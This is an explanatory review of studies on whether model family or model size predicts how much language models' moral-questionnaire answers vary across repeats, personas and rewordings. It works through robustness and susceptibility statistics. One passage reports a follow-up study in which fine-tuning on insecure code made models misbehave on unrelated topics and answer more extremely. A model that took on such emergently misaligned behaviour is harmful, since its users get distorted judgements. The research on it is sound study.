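# Model family, model scale and the variability of moral values in language models

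## What is compared: family, scale and three kinds of variance

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People ask these models for moral advice, and researchers give them moral questionnaires, much as psychologists do with human volunteers. A model may judge the same act differently when asked twice, when the wording changes, when the prompt assigns it a character to play, or when a detail of the case changes. Some models vary far more than others. Researchers have tried to predict how much a model's answers vary using its family (roughly, who made it) and its scale (roughly, how big it is).

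Whether stability varies with model family or with scale matters to both buyers and evaluators. Suppose a hospital runs a small, cheap model that gives patients' relatives one answer in the morning and another in the afternoon. If stability varies with family rather than scale, paying for the same developer's larger model will not fix this, and the hospital would do better to try another developer. Evaluators need to know whether they can infer anything about a developer's large model from testing its small one.

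Two published results, one about family and one about scale, can both be right because they measure different quantities. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) finds that family explains nearly all the differences between models in how much their answers vary on repetition. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) finds that the distance between a model's moral preferences and those of humans falls as a power law in model size, meaning that each tenfold increase in size cuts the distance by the same percentage.

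### Model family

A model family is a set of models from one developer or one series that share much of their data and training. Authors draw the boundary differently. Costa and colleagues group 15 models by provider, into Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT, Grok and Llama. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, group by series, so Mistral and Mixtral count as two families even though one company made both. Takemoto uses DeepSeek, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, plus an "Other" group for all remaining models, including GPT and Claude. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, group by shared base model, so they list OpenHermes and Zephyr under Mistral-7B because outside developers built both on Mistral's base.

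Models in these groupings have different things in common, which affects what a family effect could mean. In pre-training, the first of two main training stages, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer tunes the resulting base model into an assistant, for example with sample dialogues or human ratings of its answers. Zephyr and Mistral's own chat model share their pre-training but not their post-training. Two Claude models of different sizes come from one developer, which may well have applied similar post-training to both, but outsiders cannot check how much else they share.

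### Scale

Scale normally means the number of parameters, the numbers inside a model that are adjusted during training. This count can be ambiguous. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters at a time. Kovač and colleagues report that it has 46.7 billion parameters in total and uses 12.9 billion for any one token (a word or fragment of a word). Mixtral is therefore either almost seven times as large as the 7-billion-parameter Mistral or less than twice as large, depending on which figure is used.

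Larger models in a family are sometimes also trained on more text. The three Qwen models that Kovač and colleagues tested, with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, were trained on 2.2, 2.4 and 3 trillion tokens respectively, so a trend across them could come from either the parameter count or the amount of training text. By contrast, all three sizes of Llama-2 were trained on 2 trillion tokens.

Only the developers know the size of many of the best-known models. Sauter and Schirmer enter "unknown" for every OpenAI and Anthropic model on their list, while Takemoto uses published estimates. Costa and colleagues instead rank the models within each series, starting at 0 for the smallest and adding one for each step up. Ranking avoids guesswork, but it doesn't show whether a step up means twice the parameters or twenty times as many. Rank does not track size at all in the DeepSeek series, where V3.1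 ranks above V3 because it is the later version, although Sauter and Schirmer list both at 671 billion parameters.

### Three kinds of variance

An invented example shows what can be measured. A nurse takes leftover medicine home from the ward for a sick neighbour. An evaluator asks two models how wrong this is, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The evaluator asks each model five times, first plainly and then with the instruction to answer as a retired judge.

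| | Plain question | Mean | As a retired judge | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.0 | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.0 |
| Model Y | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 |

*Repeat noise* is the variation in a model's answers when the same prompt is repeated. Its standard deviation, or typical distance from the mean, is about 0.7 for model X and zero for model Y. *Context shift* is the change in a model's average answer when the context changes. Context means everything in the prompt besides the moral question itself: persona, earlier conversation, wording and details of the scenario. Model X shifts by 1 point and model Y by 3. *Between-model spread* is the difference between models' answers, which is 2 points on the plain question and zero when both play the judge.

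So model Y has less repeat noise than the other model but a larger context shift, and which of them is "more consistent" depends on the measure.

Repeat noise arises because a model usually draws each token at random from a list of candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the draw. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely candidate, and higher settings give the others more of a chance. Noise figures therefore depend on the temperature the experimenters choose. Costa and colleagues ran their main test at 0.1 and Sauter and Schirmer ran theirs at 1, so their raw noise figures cannot be compared directly. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 at fully deterministic settings and recorded exactly zero repeat noise on every question. They rightly treat that zero as a lower bound.

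The same two authors offer the cleanest formal version of the threefold split. They put ten questions from an international values survey to twelve models. For each model and question they take the standard deviation over ten identical prompts with different random seeds (repeat noise) and over thirty rewordings of the instructions (one kind of context shift), and for each question the standard deviation of the models' mean answers (between-model spread). Their noise-to-signal ratio is

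(repeat noise + rewording shift) ÷ between-model spread.

When the ratio is above 1, a model's own variation exceeds the typical difference between models, and a single run of the survey cannot reliably place that model relative to the others. This was true of 49 of the 117 valid model-question pairs (42%). That share is probably too high, because adding the two sources of noise overstates their combined size if they are independent, but even a somewhat lower share would be a problem for anyone who ranks models on one run.

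If repeat noise isn't measured, it also distorts the other two quantities. An evaluator who asked model X once in each condition might get a 4 with the plain prompt and a 3 with the judge persona, and conclude that the persona makes the model more lenient, when the difference could be noise. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) makes the same point about creative writing, where unmeasured noise inflates the estimates for prompt and model.

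According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging over more questions, wordings and repeats shrinks the error that each contributes, but differences due to the choice of model or temperature remain however many answers one collects within a single design. An evaluator can therefore average out the noise between repeats, while someone who asks only once, like the relative in the hospital, is exposed to all of it.

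Between-model spread also needs to be treated separately from variation within a model, because models can disagree with one another even if each one's answers never change. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) reports that models rely on different moral concerns from one another and from a representative human sample, and that these differences grow with capability.

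### Wanted and unwanted context shift

Some context shift is wanted. Kovač and colleagues have a model play a character such as Gandalf, chat about jokes, grammar or chess, and then answer a values questionnaire. Its answers should depend on the character, because somebody asked the model to play it. Any shift caused by an unrelated chat or a reworded question is unwanted, because neither gives a reason for a new moral answer.

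Whether a persona should change a model's answers also depends on the use. Kovač and colleagues note that a researcher simulating a varied population needs a model whose values change to fit the assigned character, while the developer of a public assistant may prefer one whose values stay the same, to prevent misuse.

Changes to the case itself are harder to classify. In one dilemma from Sauter and Schirmer, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. One variant replaces the hostages with "your family", another adds their terrified screams, and a third states that the killing could prevent further crimes. People surveyed in the study were more willing to break the rule in all three variants, most of all when the victims were close to them. Whether a model *should* do the same is a moral question. Someone who thinks all lives count equally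 will regard the family variant as irrelevant, and the screams arguably add no fact the reader could not have guessed. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal system might need less of this sensitivity and a personal assistant more.

### The instruments

Most of the evidence comes from four sets of questions, two of them borrowed from psychology.

Graham, Nosek and colleagues developed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to measure five kinds of moral concern, or foundations: harm and care, fairness, loyalty to the group, respect for authority, and purity. It has 30 scored items, six for each foundation. Respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to right and wrong in half of the items and how much they agree with a statement in the other half, all on a scale from 0 to 5. *The Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) gives the average scores of politically moderate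 Americans as 20.2 out of 30 on harm and 12.6 on purity.

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values identifies ten values, including benevolence, tradition, power and security. His 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire gives a score for each. Kovač and colleagues are more interested in the order of the scores than in the scores themselves. They report stability as a correlation, which measures how well a model keeps that order from one conversation to another, such as whether it still puts benevolence above power when the topic is history instead of poetry.

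The Moral Machine presents accident dilemmas for self-driving cars, and people in 233 countries have made 40 million decisions about them. The dilemmas vary nine factors, such as age, species and the number of lives at stake. Takemoto estimates how strongly each factor sways a model and measures how far these nine estimates are from those for people. The results describe average preferences and do not directly measure repeat noise.

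MoralChoice is a set of short scenarios, each with two possible actions. For *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) wrote 687 scenarios with an obvious answer (a driver can wait for a pedestrian or run him over) and 680 ambiguous ones, such as a dying mother's request for help to end her life. They present each scenario in six wordings and calculate separately how much a model's choice varies under a fixed wording and how much it changes between wordings. Sauter and Schirmer built their hostage variants on the ambiguous scenarios.

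The studies measure variation as a standard deviation on a six-point scale, a correlation between rankings or a distance in nine dimensions, and these have no common unit. This makes it much harder to compare the size of the variation across studies than to compare which predictor does better within each one.

### Share of variance explained

The usual way to compare predictors is by the fraction of the differences between models that each one accounts for. For example, two families might each have a small and a large model. In family A, the variability of the answers is 0.1 for the small model and 0.2 for the large one; in family B, it is 0.5 and 0.6. The overall mean is 0.35. The four models differ from it by 0.25, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.25, and the squares of these differences add up to 0.17, the total sum of squares.

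Replacing each model's figure with its family's mean, 0.15 or 0.55, puts every model 0.2 from the overall mean, and the four squared distances add up to 0.16. Family therefore accounts for 0.16 of the total 0.17, or 94%. Using the means for small and large models, 0.3 and 0.4, gives a sum of 0.01, so scale accounts for 6%. Statisticians call this fraction eta squared when the predictor is a grouping, such as family. The corresponding fraction for a regression, which fits a line to a numerical predictor such as parameter count, is R squared.

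A factor can have a large effect and still account for a small share of the variance. In family A the large model varies twice as much as the small one, but size accounts for only 6% of the variance because the gap between the families is so wide. If family B's figures were 0.12 and 0.22, the effect of size would still be 0.1, but its share would be 96%. Selecting different models can therefore reverse the shares. They depend just as much on the quantity measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, the prompt accounts for 36% of the variance in the originality of ideas and 4% of the variance in their number.

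Eta squared also tends to be inflated when a grouping has many small groups. Six family labels assigned at random to 15 models would "explain" 5/14 of the variance on average, or about 36%. Costa and colleagues guard against this with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels many times and counts how often the shuffled labels explain at least as much variance as the real ones.

Family and size can also explain the same differences. Suppose the four models in the first example have 2, 8, 32 and 128 billion parameters, and both of family B's models are larger than both of family A's. A single line fitted to all four, on a logarithmic scale of size, then has an R squared of 95%, while family still explains 94% of the variance. A difference between developers could therefore be mistaken for an effect of size.

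A mixed-effects model is a regression for grouped data like this. It estimates one overall slope for size and a separate starting level for each family, and the analyst can also let the slope vary by family. In the example, variability rises by 0.1 for each fourfold increase in size within either family, compared with 0.18 along the single line. With enough families, the model's estimate would move towards 0.1. The model treats the families as a sample from a wider population and pulls the estimates for families with few members towards the average. Takemoto fits a model of this kind with five groups, which is a small number for judging how much families in general differ.

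## Moral questionnaires answered in assigned personas

The best evidence that family matters comes from Costa and colleagues, who had 15 models complete the Moral Foundations Questionnaire while playing 100 different characters. They measured repeat noise and context shift on the same answers. A model's family predicts its repeat noise almost perfectly. Its context shift, or how far the characters move its answers, is much harder to predict from either family or size. They posted the paper in November 2025 and have revised it heavily since, most recently in May 2026. Some of the original findings no longer appear in it.

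### The experiment

The characters come from a published collection of synthetic personas, most of them described in a sentence or less. They include a guide to Himalayan plants, a factory worker fighting for compensation after an injury, and a traditionalist who believes in celebrating Christmas only in December. Few descriptions mention a moral or political outlook, so the model has to infer what the person would think about loyalty or purity.

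Each prompt assigns the model a character, contains one question from the questionnaire, and requests a whole number from 0 to 5 followed by the reasoning. Using a separate prompt for each question stops earlier answers from influencing later ones. With 30 questions, 100 characters and ten repeats, each model gives 30,000 answers, all at a temperature of 0.1. There are five GPT models and two from each of the other five families.

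### Robustness and susceptibility

Costa and colleagues summarise each model with two numbers. For a persona p and a question q, let μ(p,q) be the mean of the ten ratings and σ(p,q) their standard deviation. *Moral robustness*, R, is one divided by the average repeat noise:

R = 1 ÷ (average of σ(p,q) over all personas and questions)

*Moral susceptibility*, S, measures one kind of context shift. For each question, take the standard deviation of the persona means, and then average over the questions:

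τ(q) = √(average over personas of (μ(p,q) − μ(q))²)

S = average of τ(q) over all questions

where μ(q) is the mean of the persona means for that question. S is in rating points. R is in inverse rating points, so doubling R means halving the noise.

This example shows the calculation for one item, using invented ratings from three characters. Each character rates how relevant someone's lack of respect for authority is to right and wrong.

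| Character | Ten ratings | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christmas traditionalist | nine 4s, one 5 | 4.1 | 0.32 |
| Professor of particle physics | ten 2s | 2.0 | 0 |
| New York DJ and dancer | five 1s, five 2s | 1.5 | 0.53 |

The three standard deviations average 0.28, so R would be about 3.6 if every question looked like this one. The persona means lie 1.57, 0.53 and 1.03 points from their average of 2.53. The squares of these distances average 1.27, and the square root of that is 1.13, which is τ for this question. The model's answers to this question therefore vary by roughly a quarter of a point when the same persona is repeated and by more than a point between personas.

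Each persona mean comes from only ten answers, so S contains some repeat noise, but very little. Noise of 0.3 points adds about 0.3² ÷ 10, or 0.009, to the variance of the persona means. That variance is between about 0.4 and 1.1 in these models.

A more serious limitation is that S measures the size of the shifts but not their direction. A model that made the traditionalist indifferent to authority and the DJ devoted to it would get the same S as one that did the reverse. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) uses a measure that accounts for direction. It assigns one persona that stresses harm and fairness and another that stresses loyalty, authority and purity, then adds up how far each group of scores moves in the direction its persona implies. A model whose scores do not move in the expected direction counts as unsteerable by prompts.

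### Repeat noise and family

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest robustness (R), at about 108, while DeepSeek V3, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast are all near 3.3. Costa and colleagues analyse the logarithm of R, so a doubling counts the same whether R is small or large. Model family explains 96.3% of the variance in log R, and randomly shuffled family labels would explain as much less than once in 50,000 tries.

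Recomputing the share from the paper's table of R values gives the same 0.963. The usual correction for the 0.36 or so that six random groups would explain anyway,

1 − (1 − 0.963) × 14 ÷ 9,

brings the share down to about 0.94 (own arithmetic, as are the other recalculations from the paper's tables below). The 14 is the number of models minus one, and the 9 is the number of models minus the number of families.

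Claude is far ahead of the other families, but the family share is still about 0.89 without the two Claude models, so family also matters among the other five. The families form three tiers more than six distinct groups: Claude at the top, GPT and Gemini in the middle, and DeepSeek, Grok and Llama close together at the bottom. On the six loyalty questions, these tiers explain 94.8% of the variance in log R, against 95.5% for all six families. The tiers were chosen after seeing the data, which favors them, but they suggest that a buyer learns very little about a model's noise from knowing that it is a Grok rather than a Llama.

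The next table compares a smaller and a larger model in each series on the loyalty questions. It gives repeat noise as 1 ÷ R so that both measures are in rating points.

| Series (smaller, larger) | Noise, smaller | Noise, larger | Persona shift, smaller | Persona shift, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 (Haiku, Sonnet) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Flash Lite, Flash) | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 1.20 |
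| GPT-4.1 (Nano, full) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 1.01 |
| GPT-4o (Mini, full) | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Llama 4 (Scout, Maverick) | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Grok 4 (Fast, full) | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek (V3, V3.1: a newer version, not a larger one) | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

Noise rises with model size in some series and falls in others, and Costa and colleagues find no systematic size effect. A regression on the loyalty values, with a separate intercept for each series, also shows no clear effect, with log R falling by about 0.11 (standard error 0.15) for each step up in size rank. The data fit an effect of zero well, but they would also fit a moderate effect in either direction, because there are only seven series and most have two models.

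Gemini is the clearest exception to the rule that models from one family are alike. Over the whole questionnaire, Flash Lite is nearly three times as robust as the larger Flash. On the authority questions, this pair accounts for 87% of the variation within families.

Comparisons within the Claude family are much less certain, because R is one divided by a very small number and a few stray answers can change it a lot. On the purity questions, Sonnet's R is 147 (standard error 48) and Haiku's is 65 (standard error 14). On authority the order reverses, with Haiku at 94 and Sonnet at 80. Both models are far above every other model on these two foundations.

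### Persona shifts, family and size

Susceptibility varies much less from model to model. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest S, about 1.04, and GPT-4o Mini the lowest, about 0.66, a ratio of 1.6. Family explains 0.539 of the variance in S, but random family labels would explain at least that much about 14% of the time (p = 0.137). Corrected for chance, the share is about 0.28.

Costa and colleagues go too far in describing this as an absence of family structure, because with 15 models a moderate family effect could easily miss the usual threshold for significance. The best available estimate of the effect is 0.28. The data do rule out an effect comparable in size to the family effect on repeat noise.

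To estimate the effect of size, they regress S on a model's size rank within its series, again with a separate starting level for each series. S rises by 0.056 points per step in rank, with a standard error of 0.035 (p = 0.150). Size rank accounts for about 27% of the variation within series. The 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.03 to 0.14, so each step could have no effect or could raise a typical model's susceptibility by a sixth.

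The trend is stronger for loyalty, authority and purity, where the same regression on the paper's separate values gives slopes of 0.11, 0.11 and 0.09 per step. Overall S is the average over all five foundations, so an overall slope of 0.056 implies that the slopes for harm and fairness average about zero. Larger models may therefore distinguish more between characters on the three concerns people disagree about most, but not on harm and fairness. None of the three slopes is significant by itself, and nobody planned the comparison in advance, so this is a hypothesis to test on other models.

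### Which component is larger

Costa and colleagues present robustness (R) as varying widely across models and susceptibility (S) as hardly varying. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across models divided by the mean, is about 152% for R and 13% for S. Part of that contrast comes from taking the reciprocal of the noise to get R, which enlarges the differences among the least noisy models. On the loyalty questions, the coefficient is 152% for R but only 78% for the noise itself. The family result doesn't depend on taking the reciprocal, since family also explains about 95% of the variance in the untransformed loyalty noise.

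Measured in rating points, however, the models differ more in their susceptibility to personas than in their repeat noise. Average repeat noise ranges from about 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.3 for Grok 4, a difference of 0.29 points. Persona shifts range from 0.66 to 1.04, a difference of 0.38 points. Even the smallest persona shift is about twice the largest average noise.

Model family therefore predicts the smaller of the two components. On the purity questions, Grok 4's noise is unusually high at 0.41 points, but its persona shift is 1.01 points, which is about six times as large as the noise in terms of variance. Replacing Grok 4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would remove nearly all the noise, but the purity answers would still move by 0.81 points between personas.

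Whether the repeat noise or the shift between personas matters more depends on the application. A company that always uses the same system prompt, with one fixed persona, has to deal only with the noise. A platform whose customers write their own personas has to deal with both, and choosing a developer whose models have low noise will do little to reduce the shift, which is the larger of the two.

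Robustness and susceptibility are also unrelated across the 15 models, with a correlation of −0.03 (p = 0.91). A robust model can be easy or hard to shift with a persona. Costa and colleagues find a moderate negative association only for the Purity foundation, where more robust models tend to be less susceptible.

### Temperature

All of these figures depend on the temperature of 0.1. To see how much, Costa and colleagues calculated R and S at other temperatures from the probabilities that OpenAI's service reports for a model's next token. Since the prompt asks for the rating first, the probabilities of the six digits give the whole distribution of answers, with no need to repeat the question. If z(n) is the model's score for the digit n, its probability at temperature T is

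p(n) = exp(z(n) ÷ T) ÷ (sum of exp(z(m) ÷ T) over the digits m = 0 to 5).

Lowering the temperature makes a model's most likely rating even more likely. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model gives a 3 with probability 60% and a 4 with probability 40%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. At 0.1 the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives a 3 about 98% of the time and the standard deviation drops from 0.49 to 0.13. If the probabilities at temperature 1 are 90% and 10%, the less likely rating practically never appears at 0.1. Variation between repeated answers at 0.1 therefore comes almost entirely from questions on which two ratings are nearly tied.

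For the five GPT models, R falls steeply as the temperature rises, while S changes much less. The models' curves do not cross within the range studied, so their robustness ranking stays the same, though the gaps between them widen as the temperature falls. As a check, Costa and colleagues also collected 50 real answers per question and character from the smallest models at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and these answers agreed well with the calculated curves. OpenAI reports probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, which sometimes leaves out a digit. The researchers give a missing digit the lowest reported probability, and setting it to zero instead makes very little difference.

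They publish these curves only for OpenAI's models, so the result for model families is based on a single temperature. Claude's lead might well be smaller at a temperature of 0.7 or 1 if the other families behave as the GPT models do. The GPT curves don't suggest that the order of the families would change, but they don't rule it out.

### Stable values or sharply peaked answers

A high R could mean that a model has settled moral views for each character, or merely that it nearly always gives the same digit when the same character is asked the same question. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average noise of 0.01 would result if about 97 in every 100 combinations of character and question produced ten identical ratings, and the other three each produced nine identical ratings and one that differed by a point. This consistency could reflect either a considered view of the character or a superficial association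 with a word in the description.

Neither evasion nor a habit of always picking the same safe number explains Claude's apparent stability. Only 24 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 30,000 initial answers failed to yield a rating, compared with 344 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1,924 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is much noisier. Most of the failures in the experiment were not refusals but answers that opened with words such as "As a" and gave the number later. If Claude always picked the same number, its susceptibility would be close to zero, but it is similar to that of the other models.

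The answers without a persona are harder to interpret. An earlier version of the paper gives averages for 18 models answering as themselves. Most rate harm and fairness well above the other foundations. The overall means out of 5 are 4.09 for harm, 4.36 for fairness and 1.94 for purity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the most repeatable answers in assigned personas, but its profile without one is almost flat. It scores 2.00 for harm, loyalty and authority, 2.50 for purity and 3.00 for fairness. Only GPT-4.1 Nano's profile is flatter.

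That profile may not mean much, though. The standard error on Sonnet's fairness score is 1.00, which is too large to come from ten complete runs on a scale from 0 to 5. Either the figure reflects differences between questions, despite the table's caption, or the model gave very few usable answers. So the profile cannot show that Claude has firm moral values of its own, and neither can Claude's robustness score, which comes only from answers in character.

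The handling of missing answers also affected measured susceptibility. In that earlier version, if any model failed to rate a question in all 50 attempts as a given character, the authors dropped the character for every model. This removed nine characters, including a science writer, a moose researcher and a project manager who wants to learn a web-design tool, none of whom is obviously controversial. But two of the nine, a hardcore Galatasaray football fan and a sceptical statistician, are among the three that the current version found to cause especially large shifts in the average profile. Leaving them out would have made the models look less susceptible than they are.

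*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026), a follow-up study, provides the most useful evidence on what R measures. It repeated the persona experiment on four models after further training on computer code. Some copies were trained on code with security flaws, which is known to make models misbehave on unrelated topics, and others on secure code as a harmless control. Robustness fell by 75% on average after the insecure code and by 60% after the secure code. If a high R reflected firm moral values, training on harmless code should not have removed more than half of it. GPT-4o also lost 57% of its robustness on a personality questionnaire after the secure code, so the effect was not limited to moral questions.

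These results fit the view that R measures how sharply a model's answers peak. Training on secure code seems mostly to have flattened the peaks slightly without moving them. Among the combinations of character and question whose ratings varied after this training, 67% to 71% varied by a single point. After training on insecure code, 49% to 74% of the combinations with varying ratings varied by two points or more. GPT-4o's highest and lowest ratings were at least four points apart for 109 of its 3,000 combinations after the insecure code, two after the secure code, and none before either kind of training.

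R is an average, so a model whose answers often vary between 3 and 4 can have the same R as one whose answers occasionally jump from 0 to 5, although a user would find the jump much more troubling. When choosing a model for a sensitive use, it helps to compare the largest disagreements as well as the average noise.

Costa and Vicente also found that susceptibility (S) rose by between 37% and 112% after the models were trained on insecure code, largely because their answers moved towards the ends of the scale. The share of GPT-4o's answers that were either 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73%. The characters differed more from one another, but they were cruder caricatures. A larger S therefore does not always mean better role-play. If larger models do turn out to be more susceptible, researchers will need to check whether they play the characters better or only answer more extremely.

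### What changed between versions

Comparing versions of the original paper roughly tests which findings depend on the choice of models and methods. The first version covered 16 models, including GPT-5, and defined its two indices differently. The current version omits the GPT-5 models and estimates uncertainty by resampling the characters, whereas an earlier version divided them into seven groups of 13.

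| Finding | 2025 | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Family and repeat noise | Family accounts for most of the variance | Family explains 0.963 of the variance in log R |
| Size and repeat noise | No systematic effect | No systematic effect |
| Family and persona shift | Mild effect | 0.539 of the variance, p = 0.137 |
| Size and persona shift | "Clear within-family size effect" | 0.056 per step, p = 0.150 |
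| Robustness and susceptibility | Positive correlation in the first version | Correlation of −0.03, p = 0.91 |

The reported correlation between robustness and susceptibility changed twice. In the first version, more robust models were also more susceptible. In the abstract for NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, Costa and colleagues wrote that the sign of the correlation depended on the moral foundation. The current version reports no correlation except a moderate negative one for purity. The revision also left a small inconsistency in the paper, whose introduction still names Llama 4 Scout as the least susceptible model, although in the results it is GPT-4o Mini.

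The authors changed the models, the indices and the estimates of uncertainty, so we cannot tell which change removed the size effect. The effect was probably never robust, because adding or removing a few models can easily change whether such a result is statistically significant. With a standard error of 0.035, a study of this design has an 80% chance of detecting a slope only if the true slope is at least about 0.11 per step, twice the current estimate.

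By contrast, the effect of model family on repeat noise persisted through all the revisions, and it is large enough to remain when the most extreme family is dropped. Costa and colleagues infer that post-training determines robustness and pre-training determines susceptibility, but their experiment did not vary either kind of training.

### Size in other persona studies

The idea that personas influence larger models more easily predates this experiment. In *Moral Mimicry*, Simmons (2022) asked models to explain why an act was moral or immoral from the standpoint of a liberal or a conservative. Psychologists have found that American liberals appeal mainly to harm and fairness, while conservatives draw more evenly on all five moral foundations. Simmons used three published dictionaries to count the words associated with each foundation, then scored each model on how far changing the political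 identity shifted its vocabulary in the expected direction.

This score measures only context shift. Simmons ran the models at a temperature of zero and took one answer per prompt, so there was no repeat noise to observe. Unlike S, the score accounts for direction, because a shift in the wrong direction lowers it.

The largest models imitated partisan morality. Across four models, five foundations and three dictionaries, 49 of the 60 differences went in the expected direction, and the other 11 were all smaller than one percentage point. Simmons tested for an effect of size with five of Meta's OPT models, which ranged from 350 million to 30 billion parameters. The correlation between size and score was 0.69, but chance alone would produce a correlation that strong among five models about one time in five. The rise was also uneven, since the 13-billion-parameter model shifted less on harm and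 fairness than the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

The correlation with model size was only 0.23 among four GPT-3 models. It rose to 0.84 when Simmons added two GPT-3.5 models, but this is weak evidence for an effect of size. Both GPT-3.5 models have 175 billion parameters, the same as the largest GPT-3 model, yet they imitated partisans more strongly than it did. Unlike that model, they were pre-trained on data that included computer code and were tuned further afterwards. The correlation rose because these differently trained models were added at the top of the size range, and Simmons concludes that parameter count cannot be the only factor.

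*Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) finds that both family and size affect how consistently a model keeps to an assigned persona. The personas specify traits such as personality and political stance, and the study covers more than moral questions. Larger models tend to be more consistent than smaller ones in the same family. Costa and colleagues looked for a similar effect of size on how much a model's ratings vary when a question is repeated, and did not find one. The disagreement may come from the models or from the measure, since keeping to a persona can involve much more than repeating a rating. Family matters in this study too, since Ministral-8B is less consistent overall than Llama-3.1-8B, which is about the same size.

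## The same moral question after changes that should not matter

A person with settled values would answer a questionnaire the same way after a chat about chess as after one about poetry, and would not change a moral verdict because someone reworded the question or relabelled the answers. Researchers have made changes like these to measure unwanted context shift in language models. Nearly every model's answers change, often by much more than when the same question is repeated. It is much less clear whether family or size predicts the shift, because most of the researchers tested only one model from each developer. Kovač and colleagues are the exception, but the relationship between size and shift differed between the two families in which they tested a wide range of sizes.

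### Values after an unrelated chat

In 2024, Kovač and colleagues tested 21 models from six families: LLaMA-2, Mistral, Mixtral, Phi, Qwen and GPT-3.5. These models are now several generations old. One copy of a model plays a character, and a second copy plays a human user. The researchers write the user's opening message, such as the chess move 1. e4, to set the topic. After the two copies exchange three messages, the character answers each of the 40 items in the Portrait Values Questionnaire separately, always after the same chat. The characters are 60 figures from Tolkien's books and 50 real people, such as Nelson Mandela and Marilyn Monroe. In another version, the model doesn't play a character.

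Psychologists use the two measures of stability to follow people's values over the years. *Rank-order stability* is how well the order of people on one value holds, for instance whether Gandalf still scores higher than Boromir on benevolence after a change of topic. *Ipsative stability* is how well the order of values within one person holds. The invented scores below, on a scale from 1 to 6, show how a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In each cell, the first score follows a chat about chess and the second a chat about a poem.

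| Character | Benevolence | Tradition | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 5.6, 4.8 | 4.0, 3.9 | 2.0, 2.2 |
| Frodo | 5.2, 5.0 | 3.8, 4.1 | 1.8, 2.0 |
| Boromir | 4.6, 5.4 | 3.9, 3.7 | 3.0, 2.9 |

All three characters rank benevolence first, tradition second and power third after both chats, so ipsative stability is 1. The order of the characters on benevolence reverses between chats, which gives a rank correlation of −1. The correlation is −0.5 for tradition and 1 for power. Rank-order stability is the average of the three, about −0.17. The model gives every character a plausible set of values but cannot keep the differences between characters consistent across chats.

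Both measures capture context shift. Each answer is the model's most probable answer letter, so it involves no random draw. But every correlation compares chats on two different topics, so some of the instability could come from the wording of a particular chat rather than its topic.

The instruction-tuned version of Mixtral was the most stable model, with a rank-order correlation of 0.43 for the Tolkien characters and 0.50 for the real people. Qwen-72B scored 0.24 and 0.46. On the Tolkien characters, the better of two Mistral chat models reached 0.28, and the two versions of GPT-3.5 scored 0.20 and 0.15. For comparison, psychologists found a correlation of 0.57 for children from age 10 to 12 and 0.66 for adults from age 20 to 28. In every model, a new topic of small talk changed the order of the characters more than those years changed the order of the people.

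Models that were not given a character to play had higher ipsative stability, reaching 0.84 for Mixtral and 0.73 for Qwen-72B, compared with 0.66 and 0.59 in the two human groups. When Kovač and colleagues let Mixtral exchange 43 messages instead of three while playing characters, its ipsative stability stayed high, but its rank-order stability fell from 0.42 to 0.15 as the characters drifted towards one shared set of values.

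Mixtral, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 were more stable than LLaMA-2 and Phi. The same division appeared when the characters decided how many coins to give a beggar or how much time to set aside for religious practice. It almost disappeared when they decided what to do with a lost bag, because no model scored above 0.16 on that task. The division looks like a family effect, though size may account for part of it. The two Phi models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, were the smallest in the study, and Mixtral was one of the largest.

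Within the Qwen family, stability rose with size in every experiment. Ipsative stability was 0.18 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.73 for the 72-billion one. But the larger Qwen models were also trained on more text. In LLaMA-2, where all sizes were trained on the same amount of text, stability stayed mostly low from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Kovač and colleagues suspect that the amount of training data matters more than the parameter count. That is plausible, but the evidence rests on comparing one family with another, and the exceptions in LLaMA-2 suggest that size matters too. The 70-billion chat model had an ipsative stability of 0.47, and both 70-billion models were modestly stable on the religion task.

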